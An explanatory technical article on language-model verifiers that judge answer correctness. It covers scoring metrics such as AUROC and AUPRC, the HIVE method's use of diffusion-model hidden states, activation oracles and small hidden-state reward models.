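# Language-model verifiers that judge answers from supplied evidence: internal signals, continuous scores, AUROC and AUPRC

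## What does a verifier judge, and what does it return?

A verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. Developers use verifiers because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and people cannot check every answer themselves. The model that wrote the answer is called the target model. The verifier can be a separate model or the target model itself, run again with a different instruction. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes an early method of self-verification called P(True), in which a model reads its own proposed answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

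*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes a verifier for diffusion language models, which write by revising a whole masked sequence over several steps. One training example asks which beautiful sister of Castor and Pollux was the mother of Hermione. The target model answered "Leda", but in the myth Leda is the twins' mother and the sister is Helen. The verifier reads the question and the answer and should give its verdict by writing the digit 0, which means the answer is wrong (1 means it is right).

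### From a verdict to a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes every token position through a stack of layers (28 and 32 of them in the two target models of Zhao and colleagues), and each layer leaves a vector of numbers at that position, the hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would fit next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. Where the verifier is about to write its digit, two logits matter, $z_0$ for "wrong" and $z_1$ for "right", and softmax over the pair gives a score for the answer being wrong:

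$$s = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

If the logits for the Leda answer were 3.2 and 1.0, the score would be 0.90. Logits of 1.2 and 1.0 would produce the same digit but a score of 0.55, a difference that is lost if only the digit, the hard label, is kept. Some verifiers write the score out as a number instead. The judge in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives a short reason and then a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct.

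To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which the verifier flags an answer. The positive class is the class a detector looks for, which here is wrong answers. Suppose a verifier reads 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 25, of which 15 are wrong. Its true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong answers it flags, 15 of 20 or 0.75. Its false positive rate is the share of right answers it flags, 10 of 80 or 0.125. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 15 of 25 or 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers not flagged, or 0.81. A verifier that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 0.80 on these answers but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

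Two further measures do not require a fixed threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer scores above a randomly drawn right one, with ties counted as half. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold varies.

Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and some use both conventions in a single table. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) treat correct answers as the positive class for AUROC, but errors as the positive class for average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC. Reversing both the score and the class leaves AUROC unchanged but generally changes AUPRC, so an AUPRC for finding correct answers cannot be used in place of one for finding errors.

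### What the verifier receives

A verifier needs at least the question and the answer. *VerifyBench* (2025) includes a prompt with only these two inputs, a math problem and a solution, and an instruction to end with yes or no. Without other evidence, a verifier must rely on what it learned in training, so it can catch the wrong answer "Leda" if that training covered the family tree. A developer can also supply a source document, such as a passage on Helen's relatives, or a reference answer, here "Helen".

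*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how much these additions matter by holding the judge fixed and changing its input, using 500 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from the benchmark HaluEval QA. With only the question and answer, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645. With the supporting knowledge added, it reached 0.852, and with the reference answer instead, it reached 0.919. Part of the last gain arises because a correct answer simply repeats the reference, which makes it easy to accept. Recall on the hallucinated answers is the fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller, with 0.882 for the reference and 0.850 for the knowledge. The run was exploratory, though two repeats with the reference answer gave almost the same figures.

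More context did not always help. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question and gave the judge only the answer, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, and the share of correct answers the judge flagged fell from 54% to 20%. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and mark down anything that differed, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so this remains a guess. A reference answer is good evidence where only one answer is acceptable, but it made the judge less accurate on news summaries. The judge scored 0.769 with the article alone and 0.618 when a human-written reference summary was added, presumably because one faithful summary may contain sentences that another leaves out.

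A stronger judge did not make up for a missing document. On 1,100 claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. One of the paper's cases shows why. Someone wanted to know what it usually costs to build an upper storey onto a home, and a system that had retrieved three passages replied that they did not answer the question. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When given the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them listed a range of prices per square foot. The judge needed the passages to detect the error because the reply was otherwise careful and well written.

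Internal signals are another kind of evidence, read from inside a model while it runs, such as the hidden states of the target model as it wrote "Leda". Unlike a document, which bears on whether a claim is true, a hidden state reflects what was happening in the model that made the claim, so it helps only to the extent that a learned pattern links such states to errors. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) motivates the use of these signals by noting that a model may assign high likelihood to an unsupported answer, or show uncertainty on a few tokens while the text as a whole stays fluent. Using them requires access to the model's internals and usually a set of labelled answers for training.

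### Graders and verifiers

Those labels come from a grader, which sees the reference answer. A verifier has to work without it, because the reference answer isn't available when the verifier is used. The two are easy to confuse, since both are often language models that read an answer and return a verdict. Zhao and colleagues start from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for both. The grader receives the question, every accepted answer and the target model's answer, and assigns 1 only if the target model's answer matches an accepted one in meaning; fixed rules can then overturn its decision. The verifier, which is trained further, receives the question, the target model's answer and the evidence from hidden states, but never the accepted answers. Tong and colleagues divide the work in the same way. A grader need not be a language model. For grade-school arithmetic, Gulati and Wunder parse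 the final number and compare it with the reference.

It follows that the 0.919 for a judge holding the reference answer is no target for a verifier. It describes a grader's job.

Graders also make mistakes, which affect both a verifier's training and its test results. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list of references was incomplete. A verifier that correctly accepts one of those 66 answers is marked wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference with an incorrect one and found that graders tended to disregard it and rely on what they had already learned. That test is artificial, but a grader could also disregard a genuine reference that conflicts strongly with what it has learned.

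The labels also define "hallucination", usually more broadly than the word suggests. Tong and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if the context, the reference or factual knowledge contradicts it or cannot support it. Zhao and colleagues include incomplete answers, irrelevant answers and errors of reasoning. They tell the grader to choose "wrong" when unsure, and an answer also counts as wrong if the grader's output is too malformed to parse. Under these rules, between 61% and 83% of the target models' answers were hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. These percentages are the error rates of two fairly small models on hard factual questions, not the rates at which they invented facts. "Leda", for example, is an ordinary mistake that names a real figure from the right family, and its type is labelled "factual error". "Wrong answer" is a plainer name for the category,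 though it also includes answers the grader could not confirm.

### The answer's score and the verdict's confidence

A verifier's score can estimate whether the answer is wrong, as the 0.90 for "Leda" does, or whether the verifier's own verdict is right. Researchers report AUROC for both, often with little indication of which they mean.

Suppose a verifier judges four answers to the question about Castor and Pollux, with a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented. Confidence in the verdict is the probability the verifier assigns to the verdict it gives. Clytemnestra was also the twins' sister, but not Hermione's mother.

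| Answer | In fact | Score for "wrong" | Verdict | Verdict is | Confidence in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leda | wrong | 0.90 | wrong | correct | 0.90 |
| Helen of Sparta | right | 0.70 | wrong | mistaken | 0.70 |
| Clytemnestra | wrong | 0.40 | right | mistaken | 0.60 |
| Helen | right | 0.35 | right | correct | 0.65 |

For the answer score, AUROC compares each wrong answer with each right one, giving four pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except Clytemnestra against Helen of Sparta, so AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. For the verdict's confidence, AUROC compares each correct verdict with each mistaken one, again giving four pairs. The correct verdict has higher confidence in every pair except Helen against Helen of Sparta, so AUROC is also 0.75.

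The answer score and the verdict confidence both have an AUROC of 0.75, but they have different uses. If a person has time to check one answer, the answer score picks out Leda, a wrong answer that the verifier has already caught. Low confidence in the verdict picks out Clytemnestra, a wrong answer that the verifier let through. The two AUROCs can also change independently. If Helen's score drops to 0.10, the order of the four answers stays the same, so the first AUROC remains 0.75, while the second rises to 1.0. If instead Clytemnestra scores 0.75 and Helen of Sparta 0.45, the first AUROC becomes 1.0 and the second is undefined, because there are no mistaken verdicts to compare with the correct ones. This happened in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), where GPT-5.5 made no errors in the forced-choice trials, which left the AUROC of its confidence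 undefined. With only a few errors, the AUROC can be calculated but means little, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) marks such values as based on too few cases to interpret.

Published results contain the same coincidence. Zhao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 in one of their settings, for ranking wrong answers above right ones. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) also reports 0.91, on a benchmark of scientific claims, for telling a judge's correct verdicts from its mistaken ones. Neither result is better, because they measure different things. A judge can be accurate even when a method's confidence scores don't identify its mistakes. In one of *VERDI*'s in-house tests, which checks text for exaggerated promises, the judge's verdicts were 96.0% accurate, but the method's confidence in those verdicts had an AUROC of 0.459, slightly worse than chance.

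Terms from psychology help to some extent in distinguishing a judgment from confidence in it. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, separate a first task, making the judgment, from a second, rating one's confidence in it. Li and Steyvers (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that an AUROC for correct against incorrect decisions is not the usual one for positive against negative labels. But the term "Type-2" can describe confidence in either the target model's answer or the verifier's judgment. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses it for how well a model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. That confidence is an answer score in this report's terms, because the decision in doubt is the target model's answer. The classification depends on whether the score is meant to reveal the target model's mistakes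 or the verifier's.

Differences in judging skill also complicate comparisons of verifiers by their confidence in their verdicts. Servajean and Servajean point out that how well a verifier judges answers determines how much information is available for rating its confidence, so its confidence can have a higher AUROC merely because it judges better. Their remedy, taken from psychology, is to calculate how skilled an ideal observer would have to be at judging answers to produce the observed confidence ratings, then divide that by the skill the verifier actually showed. The method requires a first decision with two options. A verdict of right or wrong meets this requirement, but a freely written answer such as "Leda" does not, as Cacioli notes of open-ended questions in general.

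## How can hidden states be selected and passed to a second model?

A single answer produces far more hidden states than a second model could process. To reduce the number, HIVE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, records a sample of the target model's hidden states as it writes, uses a trained network to pick 16 small groups, and turns each group into a vector that the verifier receives in the same form as a word. The target models are two diffusion language models, Dream and LLaDA.

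### The trail a diffusion language model leaves

Most language models write from left to right and compute the hidden states of each position once. A diffusion language model starts from a response of fixed length in which every position holds a mask, a placeholder for a token. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, LLaDA. At each step, LLaDA predicts a token for every masked position at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and masks the others again, until no masks remain. Each step processes the whole response, so it produces a new set of hidden states and a provisional version of the answer. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaDA's final answers were correct on 68.5% of the grade-school math problems in the benchmark GSM8K, while a correct answer appeared at some step on 80.5%. The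 provisional answers also tended to change less in meaning from step to step on questions that the model answered correctly, so the intermediate steps contain information about correctness that the finished text lacks.

### Which hidden states HIVE records

HIVE keeps only the last eight steps. At each step, it records the hidden states of every layer at the last token position of the answer and at up to 16 positions whose token has changed since the previous step. The changed positions are where the model has just made a choice. The last position is recorded even when no token has changed.

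LLaDA never alters a token once it has kept it, so a "changed" position is nearly always one where a word has just replaced a mask. HIVE finds these positions by comparing the inputs of successive passes, so it reads the hidden state on the first pass whose input includes the new word. If LLaDA chose "Leda" within the last eight steps, the sample would include the hidden state at that name just after the choice.

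Some evidence supports looking at late steps. In *DynHD*, Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of the most uncertain tokens, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. Entropy fell steadily in correct answers but often levelled off or rose again near the end in wrong ones. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA's uncertainty still carried information about eventual correctness late in the process, but this result comes from only three runs and used masked text rather than questions.

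Other results suggest that eight steps may be too few. According to *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025), up to 99% of test cases decode correctly with half the steps. In *Denoising Time Matters* (2026), disturbing early steps changed a response's meaning, while disturbing late steps mostly changed its wording. The target model may well have settled on "Leda" before HIVE began recording. Late hidden states can still reflect an uncertain early choice, since the model recomputes them from the whole response, but the recording would lack the steps at which "Leda" and "Helen" were both candidates.

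When an answer is shorter than the fixed response length, the model fills the remaining positions with end-of-sequence tokens, so the last position may hold padding. Nie and colleagues also have the instruction-tuned LLaDA write in blocks from left to right, and with that setting the last eight steps could fall in a block that contains only padding. Qian and colleagues found that padding carries little information about hallucination and remove it before computing their scores. However, they measured entropy, and a hidden state can hold more information than that. In both Dream and LLaDA, a position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so the state at a padding token can draw on the entire answer. The last-token vectors seem to contribute, since HIVE's AUROC fell by about two points without them.

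The two target models also differ in which token they predict from the hidden state at a given position. LLaDA predicts the token at that same position, while Dream predicts the next one. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, deliberately kept next-token prediction from Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model whose weights they started from. HIVE records the same positions in both models, so in Dream the last-layer state at "Leda" is used to predict the token after the name.

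### Compressing the vectors

A LLaDA hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Seventeen positions, 32 layers and eight steps give 4,352 vectors per answer, which take up about 36 megabytes at two bytes a number. Storing them for the 88,966 examples from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, would take about 3.2 terabytes. HIVE reduces each vector to 64 numbers, which cuts the total to about 50 gigabytes.

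Zhao and colleagues shorten each vector by random projection, which multiplies it by a fixed random matrix that needs no training. They call their version "OPORP-style", after the method in *OPORP* (Li and Li, 2023), which combines one permutation with one random projection. That method shuffles the entries of a vector, flips the sign of each with probability one half, divides the result into equal bins and adds up the entries in each bin. Reducing 4,096 numbers to 64 takes 64 bins of 64 entries each.

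It may seem surprising that anything useful survives this. Take two vectors $u$ and $v$, give both the same shuffle and the same signs, and call their bin sums $x_b$ and $y_b$. Multiplying $x_b$ by $y_b$ produces terms of two kinds. In a term such as $u_i v_i$ the random sign appears twice and cancels. In a term such as $u_i v_j$ two independent signs remain, and these terms average out to zero. Over all bins,

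$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_b x_b y_b\Big] = \sum_i u_i v_i .$$

The inner product is therefore right on average, and the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the two lengths, is approximately right. With 64 bins, Li and Li's error formula gives a standard error for the cosine of at most about 0.12 for unrelated vectors and 0.02 for vectors whose true cosine is 0.9. Hidden states that are similar in the target model stay similar after compression, which is necessary for a later network to learn from them.

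HIVE's implementation, as described in the appendix, instead uses a separate dense matrix of Gaussian random numbers for each layer, made orthogonal and scaled by $\sqrt{d/r}$, where $d$ is the original width and $r$ the compressed one. For LLaDA the factor is $\sqrt{4096/64} = 8$, which restores the average length of the vectors. This preserves similarity in much the same way, without the shuffling and the bins. But since each layer has its own matrix, one can compare compressed vectors across steps and answers only within a layer. Because the projection is untrained, the stored vectors don't depend on the labels, so a developer can change the labels without running the target model again.

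### From positions to units

HIVE groups the compressed vectors into units, one for each combination of step and layer. Each unit has 128 numbers, 64 from the last token's vector followed by 64 from the mean of the changed tokens' vectors. If no token changed, the second half is all zeros. Averaging makes all units the same size, however many tokens changed, so one network can score them.

The drawback is that the state at "Leda" gets mixed with the states at whichever words appeared in the same step. *DeMTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes HIVE among detectors that select informative steps, and argues more broadly that such methods lose the joint pattern of tokens and steps. It reports that in some wrong answers the model stayed uncertain about a few tokens to the end while becoming confident about the others. In other wrong answers, one unstable token seemed to disrupt related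 tokens. A mean over the changed tokens would blur both patterns. The DeMTS detector keeps a separate history for each of several learned groups of tokens, but it works mainly from entropy, a single number per token and step, so it describes the model's state less fully than HIVE does.

### Choosing 16 units

With eight steps, Dream's 28 layers give 224 units and LLaDA's 32 layers give 256. HIVE passes 16 of these to the verifier, about 7% of Dream's total. This selection is based on the expectation that useful evidence is concentrated in a few places, so passing every unit would give the verifier a long prefix of mostly weak signals.

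A small network called the selector chooses among the units. The same pattern of numbers may mean different things early and late in the window, or in a low layer and a high one, so the selector also takes each unit's step and layer as input. Each step and each layer has its own embedding, a vector of 16 numbers learned during training. The appendix describes appending both embeddings to the unit, which gives 160 numbers in total, though the main text writes this as a sum. The same network turns each unit's 160 numbers into a single score, and a softmax over all 224 scores gives each unit a weight $p_i$.

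Nobody has labelled which units are informative, so the selector has to learn this indirectly. HIVE passes a weighted sum of the units to a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is wrong. HIVE trains the selector and probe together, raising a unit's score if more weight on that unit would have improved the prediction.

Keeping exactly 16 units creates a difficulty here. A network learns from gradients, which measure how the error responds to a tiny change in each score. A tiny change in the scores nearly always leaves the same 16 units on top, so the gradient is zero and the selector learns nothing. The straight-through top-K operator gets around this by using one rule to compute the result and another to compute the gradient. Let $h_i$ be 1 for the 16 units with the highest scores and 0 for the rest. A common way to write the operator is

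$$m_i = h_i + p_i - \mathrm{sg}(p_i),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that the training software treats the quantity as a constant. The two copies of $p_i$ cancel, which leaves $m_i = h_i$, and only the top 16 units count. When the software computes gradients, $h_i$ and the constant drop out, and the gradient passes through $p_i$ as though the choice had been a smooth one.

Suppose three units have scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1, and only one can be selected. Their softmax weights are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.08. The probe receives only the first unit, but the gradient also reflects how the prediction would have changed with more weight on the second. If more weight would have helped, the second unit's score rises and may overtake the first. The gradient is approximate because it is computed as if the softmax weights had been used, when the probe actually received a single unit. This method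 lets the probe train on the same kind of sparse selection that the verifier will later receive, while units outside the top 16 can still be selected later in training.

The training loss also contains an entropy term, computed from the weights $w_j$ of the 16 chosen units:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j \log w_j$$

The entropy of the weights is 0 if one unit has all the weight and 2.77 if all 16 share it equally. Adding it to a loss favours selections in which a few units dominate. Zhao and colleagues include it to make the selection more stable, but they multiply it by 0.001, so it adds less than 0.003 to the loss. A probe that guessed at even odds would have a classification loss of 0.69, so the entropy term can hardly affect the selection unless the alternatives have nearly equal classification losses.

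After training, HIVE scores the units of each answer and keeps the top 16. For the answer "Leda", the list begins with layer 27 at steps 2 and 3, with layers and steps both numbered from zero. Layer 27 would be the last layer in Dream.

### Turning units into a prefix

Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The layers can also process vectors that don't come from words, so continuous prefix conditioning can place extra vectors in front of the text embeddings. Every later position can use these vectors through attention, just as it uses earlier words. Prefix-tuning, the method HIVE builds on, learns one set of vectors for a task and reuses it for every input. HIVE instead computes a new set for each answer, called the evidence prefix, because it has to carry evidence about that answer.

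Passing the evidence as vectors also keeps the verifier's input short. Sixteen units of 128 numbers each contain 2,048 numbers, and writing these out as digits would take several times the verifier's input limit of 1,024 tokens. As a prefix of vectors, they take up 16 positions.

A trained network, the prefix encoder, maps each unit from 128 numbers to the width of the verifier's embeddings. It then combines the result with embeddings for the unit's step and layer, which identify its place in the process, and for the weight the selector gave it. The mapping has to be learned because the target model's compressed states are new to the verifier. This is true even for Dream, which began from Qwen2.5 weights and has the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier's family and size, because random projection has removed any shared coordinate system. Random projection also allows the same design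 to work for LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues trained from scratch.

### The prompt and the required output

A system message and a user message follow the prefix. The system message tells the model that it is a verifier, that it has already received hidden evidence through prefix embeddings, and that it must return a single JSON object, a structured record with named fields. The user message gives the task, the question and the target model's answer, then lists the 16 selected units as pairs of step and layer numbers and specifies the output format. These pairs identify only where the evidence came from, since its content is in the prefix vectors.

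Even so, the list depends on the target model's hidden states, because the selector used those states to choose the pairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave both the list and the vectors out of their text-only control, which is the same verifier trained without internal signals.

During training, the verifier learns to write a target record with four fields. For the answer "Leda", they are as follows.

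| Field | Target | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0, meaning wrong | The grader's label |
| Hallucination type | Factual error | The grader's type label |
| Evidence | The 16 step-layer pairs | Copied from the prompt |
| Rationale | A sentence naming "Leda (or Leta)" as the suspect words | A template filled in from the grader's output |

The fixed format puts the decision digit in a predictable place, so the evaluation software can read the decision logits there and compute a continuous score. The verifier outputs the digit before it names a type or writes a rationale, so neither can influence the verdict.

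A generated rationale is not evidence that the verifier found the error in the hidden states, and it doesn't explain how the verifier reached its verdict. In the "Leda" example, the rationale attributes the verdict to the hidden evidence and then names the suspect words. But those words came from the grader, which had read the accepted answers and had no access to the hidden states. Training rewards the verifier for reproducing this sentence, template included. On Dream's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 65.9% of the verifier's records matched the target in every field, including a word-for-word identical rationale. Freely written explanations would almost never match that closely. Zhao and colleagues treat rationales, hallucination types and listed pairs as auxiliary outputs, without claiming that they reveal causes.

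The evidence field needs similar caution because the verifier copies the pairs it reports from the selector's list rather than choosing them. The evaluation checks that the verifier has copied them exactly and in order.

### Training in two stages

HIVE first trains the selector with its probe, then uses the trained selector to export 16 units for every example, and finally trains the verifier. Separating these stages saves a lot of computation. The selector takes 5 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, while the verifier takes 20 to 90 hours. Training both at once would mean passing all 224 units to a seven-billion-parameter model, or repeating the selection throughout the verifier's long training run.

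Because of this separation, the selector learns which units help a small probe that receives no text, whereas the verifier also reads the question and the answer. The selector may therefore favour a unit that signals an error the verifier would have caught from the text over one that signals an error the text doesn't reveal, and training the verifier can't correct that choice.

In the second stage, HIVE trains the prefix encoder together with the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the verifier's weights stay fixed because HIVE uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. HIVE sets their inner dimension to 8, so adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, which matters for a verifier with seven billion parameters, and the small update preserves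 most of the model's existing knowledge of language and facts. Training makes four passes over the data, with one weight update for every eight examples.

The training loss measures how well the verifier predicts each next token of the target record. HIVE labels the prefix positions −100 so that the training software skips them when computing the loss. These positions hold vectors that don't correspond to words, so there is no correct token to compare a prediction with. HIVE also leaves the prompt out of the loss, because the verifier doesn't need to learn to write questions. The prefix encoder still learns, because the verifier attends to the prefix when it predicts the decision digit. An error at that digit therefore sends a gradient back through the prefix vectors to the encoder.

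However, the decision is a single digit in a long record. Unless HIVE gives that digit extra weight, most of the loss comes from other tokens, especially the 16 copied pairs, which the verifier can get right without using the hidden states.

### What it costs to run

Zhao and colleagues timed the system on 100 TriviaQA questions, one at a time on a single H100, with Dream as the target model. Writing the answer alone took 1,284 milliseconds on average. Writing and checking it took 2,465 milliseconds with the text-only control and 3,241 with HIVE, or 31% more. Peak memory rose from 42.6 to 47.5 gigabytes. HIVE improves AUROC by an average of 3.15 points over the text-only control.

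Obtaining the evidence accounts for little of the added time. Recording the hidden states took 126 milliseconds and selecting the units took 8. Recording happens while the target model writes, so the answer doesn't have to be generated twice, but HIVE can't check an answer that arrives as text alone. The verifier took 1,730 milliseconds, compared with roughly 1,180 for the text-only control after subtracting the time for writing the answer. HIVE's verifier has to write out all 16 pairs, and this longer output is a likelier cause of the difference than the 16 extra input positions, which can't account for much of it. If only the score is needed, stopping the verifier right after the decision digit should save much of this time and would lose only the type, the copied list and the templated rationale.

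Preparation takes more compute. For each pair of target model and benchmark, running the target model and storing its compressed states took 40 to 70 hours on one H100, and the whole process from recording to evaluation took 70 to 190 hours. A developer who replaces the target model would have to repeat most of this work, because the selector and the prefix encoder are trained on the hidden states of one particular model.

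## What other ways are there to use internal signals in a verdict?

HIVE's verifier judges only whether an answer is wrong. Some other designs accept any question about the hidden states. Others also judge only whether an answer is wrong, but they replace the seven-billion-parameter verifier with a network thousands of times smaller, or read the hidden states of a different model.

### Adding hidden states inside a second model

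A probe returns a number or a class, so each new question requires a new probe. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a copy of a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about the original model's hidden states. To make training data, they gave the original model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary request, and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then inserted the original model's hidden states into the copy and trained it to give the right answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists among the method's limitations that the copy may not work well on hidden states unlike those in its training data.

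Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a much wider range of tasks. They called the models activation oracles ("activations" is another word for hidden states). An oracle's prompt gives the layer that the hidden states come from, a question mark as a placeholder for each hidden state, and a question. To check the answer "Leda", someone could record the target model's hidden states at that name and the tokens around it, then ask the oracle "Is this statement true?"

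The placeholders pass through the oracle's first two layers like any other tokens. The software then adds one recorded hidden state to the vector at each placeholder. If $h$ is the oracle's own vector at that position and $v$ is the recorded hidden state, the result is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} .$$

Dividing $v$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by the length of $h$ makes the two parts of the sum equally long. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v$ is (16, −12), with length 20. The direction of $v$ is (0.8, −0.6). Five times that is (4, −3), so $h'$ is (7, 1). A recorded vector of (160, −120) would give the same result. One formula can therefore handle hidden states from layers with very different typical lengths, but the oracle can't use the length of $v$, which might hold evidence.

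Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the vectors at the placeholders grew during training, about 20-fold if the insertion came after the first layer and 100,000-fold if it came after the second. They don't give a cause. One possible cause is that overwriting discards the placeholder's own vector, which addition would keep, so the training loss does little to limit its size. Overwriting can still work, though. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 overwrites the vector after the first layer, with the inserted vector scaled to a fixed length.

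The training mixture has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives hidden states from web pages or conversations and predicts the words just before or after the recorded positions, which requires no labels. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, and 64,000 come from *LatentQA*. Some of the classification examples ask whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true. This is close to a verifier's task, except that the target model only read the statement, whereas it wrote "Leda" itself. Training took 10 hours on one H100 for an eight-billion-parameter model.

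The oracles did best at extracting information that a target model had but didn't state. In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal signals. There is much less evidence on wrong answers. Karvonen and colleagues tried the oracle on one answer, about the film *Her*, that gave 14 details, three of them wrong. The oracle flagged three details, two of which were wrong. Asking the target model follow-up questions about its own answer worked about as well, so they didn't pursue the idea.

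In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the original oracle's input and training data. They gave it hidden states from five neighbouring layers, around two-thirds of the way through the target model, instead of from one layer at a time. They also doubled the strength of the addition, which would make $h'$ equal to (11, −2) in the example above. For the word-prediction task, they replaced web pages with the target model's own writing.

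Bauer and colleagues got their largest gain from new questions. The original questions were about the user's prompt, and an oracle could often answer them by reconstructing the text from the hidden states, a shortcut called text inversion. For the new set, another language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the hidden states for that part. On a benchmark where 0 means chance, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal, though they found the oracle less vague and much easier to use.

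Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, but never clearly beat them. In one experiment, an oracle trained to use the preceding text instead of the hidden states performed about as well, though the researchers consider this result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. Oracles are useful for open-ended questions, such as why the target model changed its answer halfway through, but a probe may be enough for a verdict on whether an answer is wrong.

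### A small network on the target model's hidden states

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) chooses among a target model's several solutions to a math problem without using a second language model. It finds the end of each reasoning step from line breaks and punctuation, and takes the target model's last-layer hidden state just before that point. This gives at most 100 vectors per solution. A linear map reduces each vector to 256 numbers, a two-layer network combines information across the steps, and the average of the results becomes a single score. The whole verifier has 2 to 3 million parameters.

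Training needs only the correctness of each final answer, and no one has to label the individual steps. For every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, with scores $s_c$ and $s_w$, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_c - s_w)}\big).$$

If the correct solution scores 2.0 and the incorrect one 0.5, the loss is 0.20. With the scores swapped, it is 1.70. Two correct solutions never form a pair, so training doesn't force an arbitrary order on them.

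This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same problem, so adding 10 to every score for one problem would leave it unchanged. A score of 1.5 may therefore not mean the same thing for two problems. HSRM can pick the best of eight solutions, but flagging a single wrong answer requires a threshold that holds across problems, and Li and Zhu report only comparisons within a problem. They also tried a loss computed on each solution separately, which pushes scores towards a common scale. On GSM8K, this lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 85.9% to 83.9%.

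In the main tests, HSRM had to choose the best of eight solutions from four sizes of Qwen3 on four math benchmarks. It matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 settings. It also won all six comparisons on Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points. A further test used GSM8K solutions from the smallest Qwen3 model and varied the verifier's input while keeping its size similar.

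| Input | Accuracy of chosen solution | AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Hidden states at every step, last layer | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| Hidden states at every step, last four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and hidden states, last four layers | 86.2% | 0.707 |

Most of the benefit comes from the final hidden state alone. But the text-only network was trained from scratch on solutions to at most 500 problems, and its AUROC is barely above chance, so outperforming it is little evidence of how hidden states compare with a pretrained verifier given the same text. A seven-billion-parameter text verifier already trained to judge math outperformed HSRM on the harder benchmarks, although HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation.

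Simple scores computed without training also came close to HSRM. For each setting, Li and Zhu took the best of several such scores, including the solution's total log-probability and its length. HSRM beat this best score in 12 of 16 settings, tied in two and lost in two, but its largest gain was 2.4 points and eight of the 12 gains were below one point. The comparison gives the simple scores an advantage, because a developer would have to choose one in advance.

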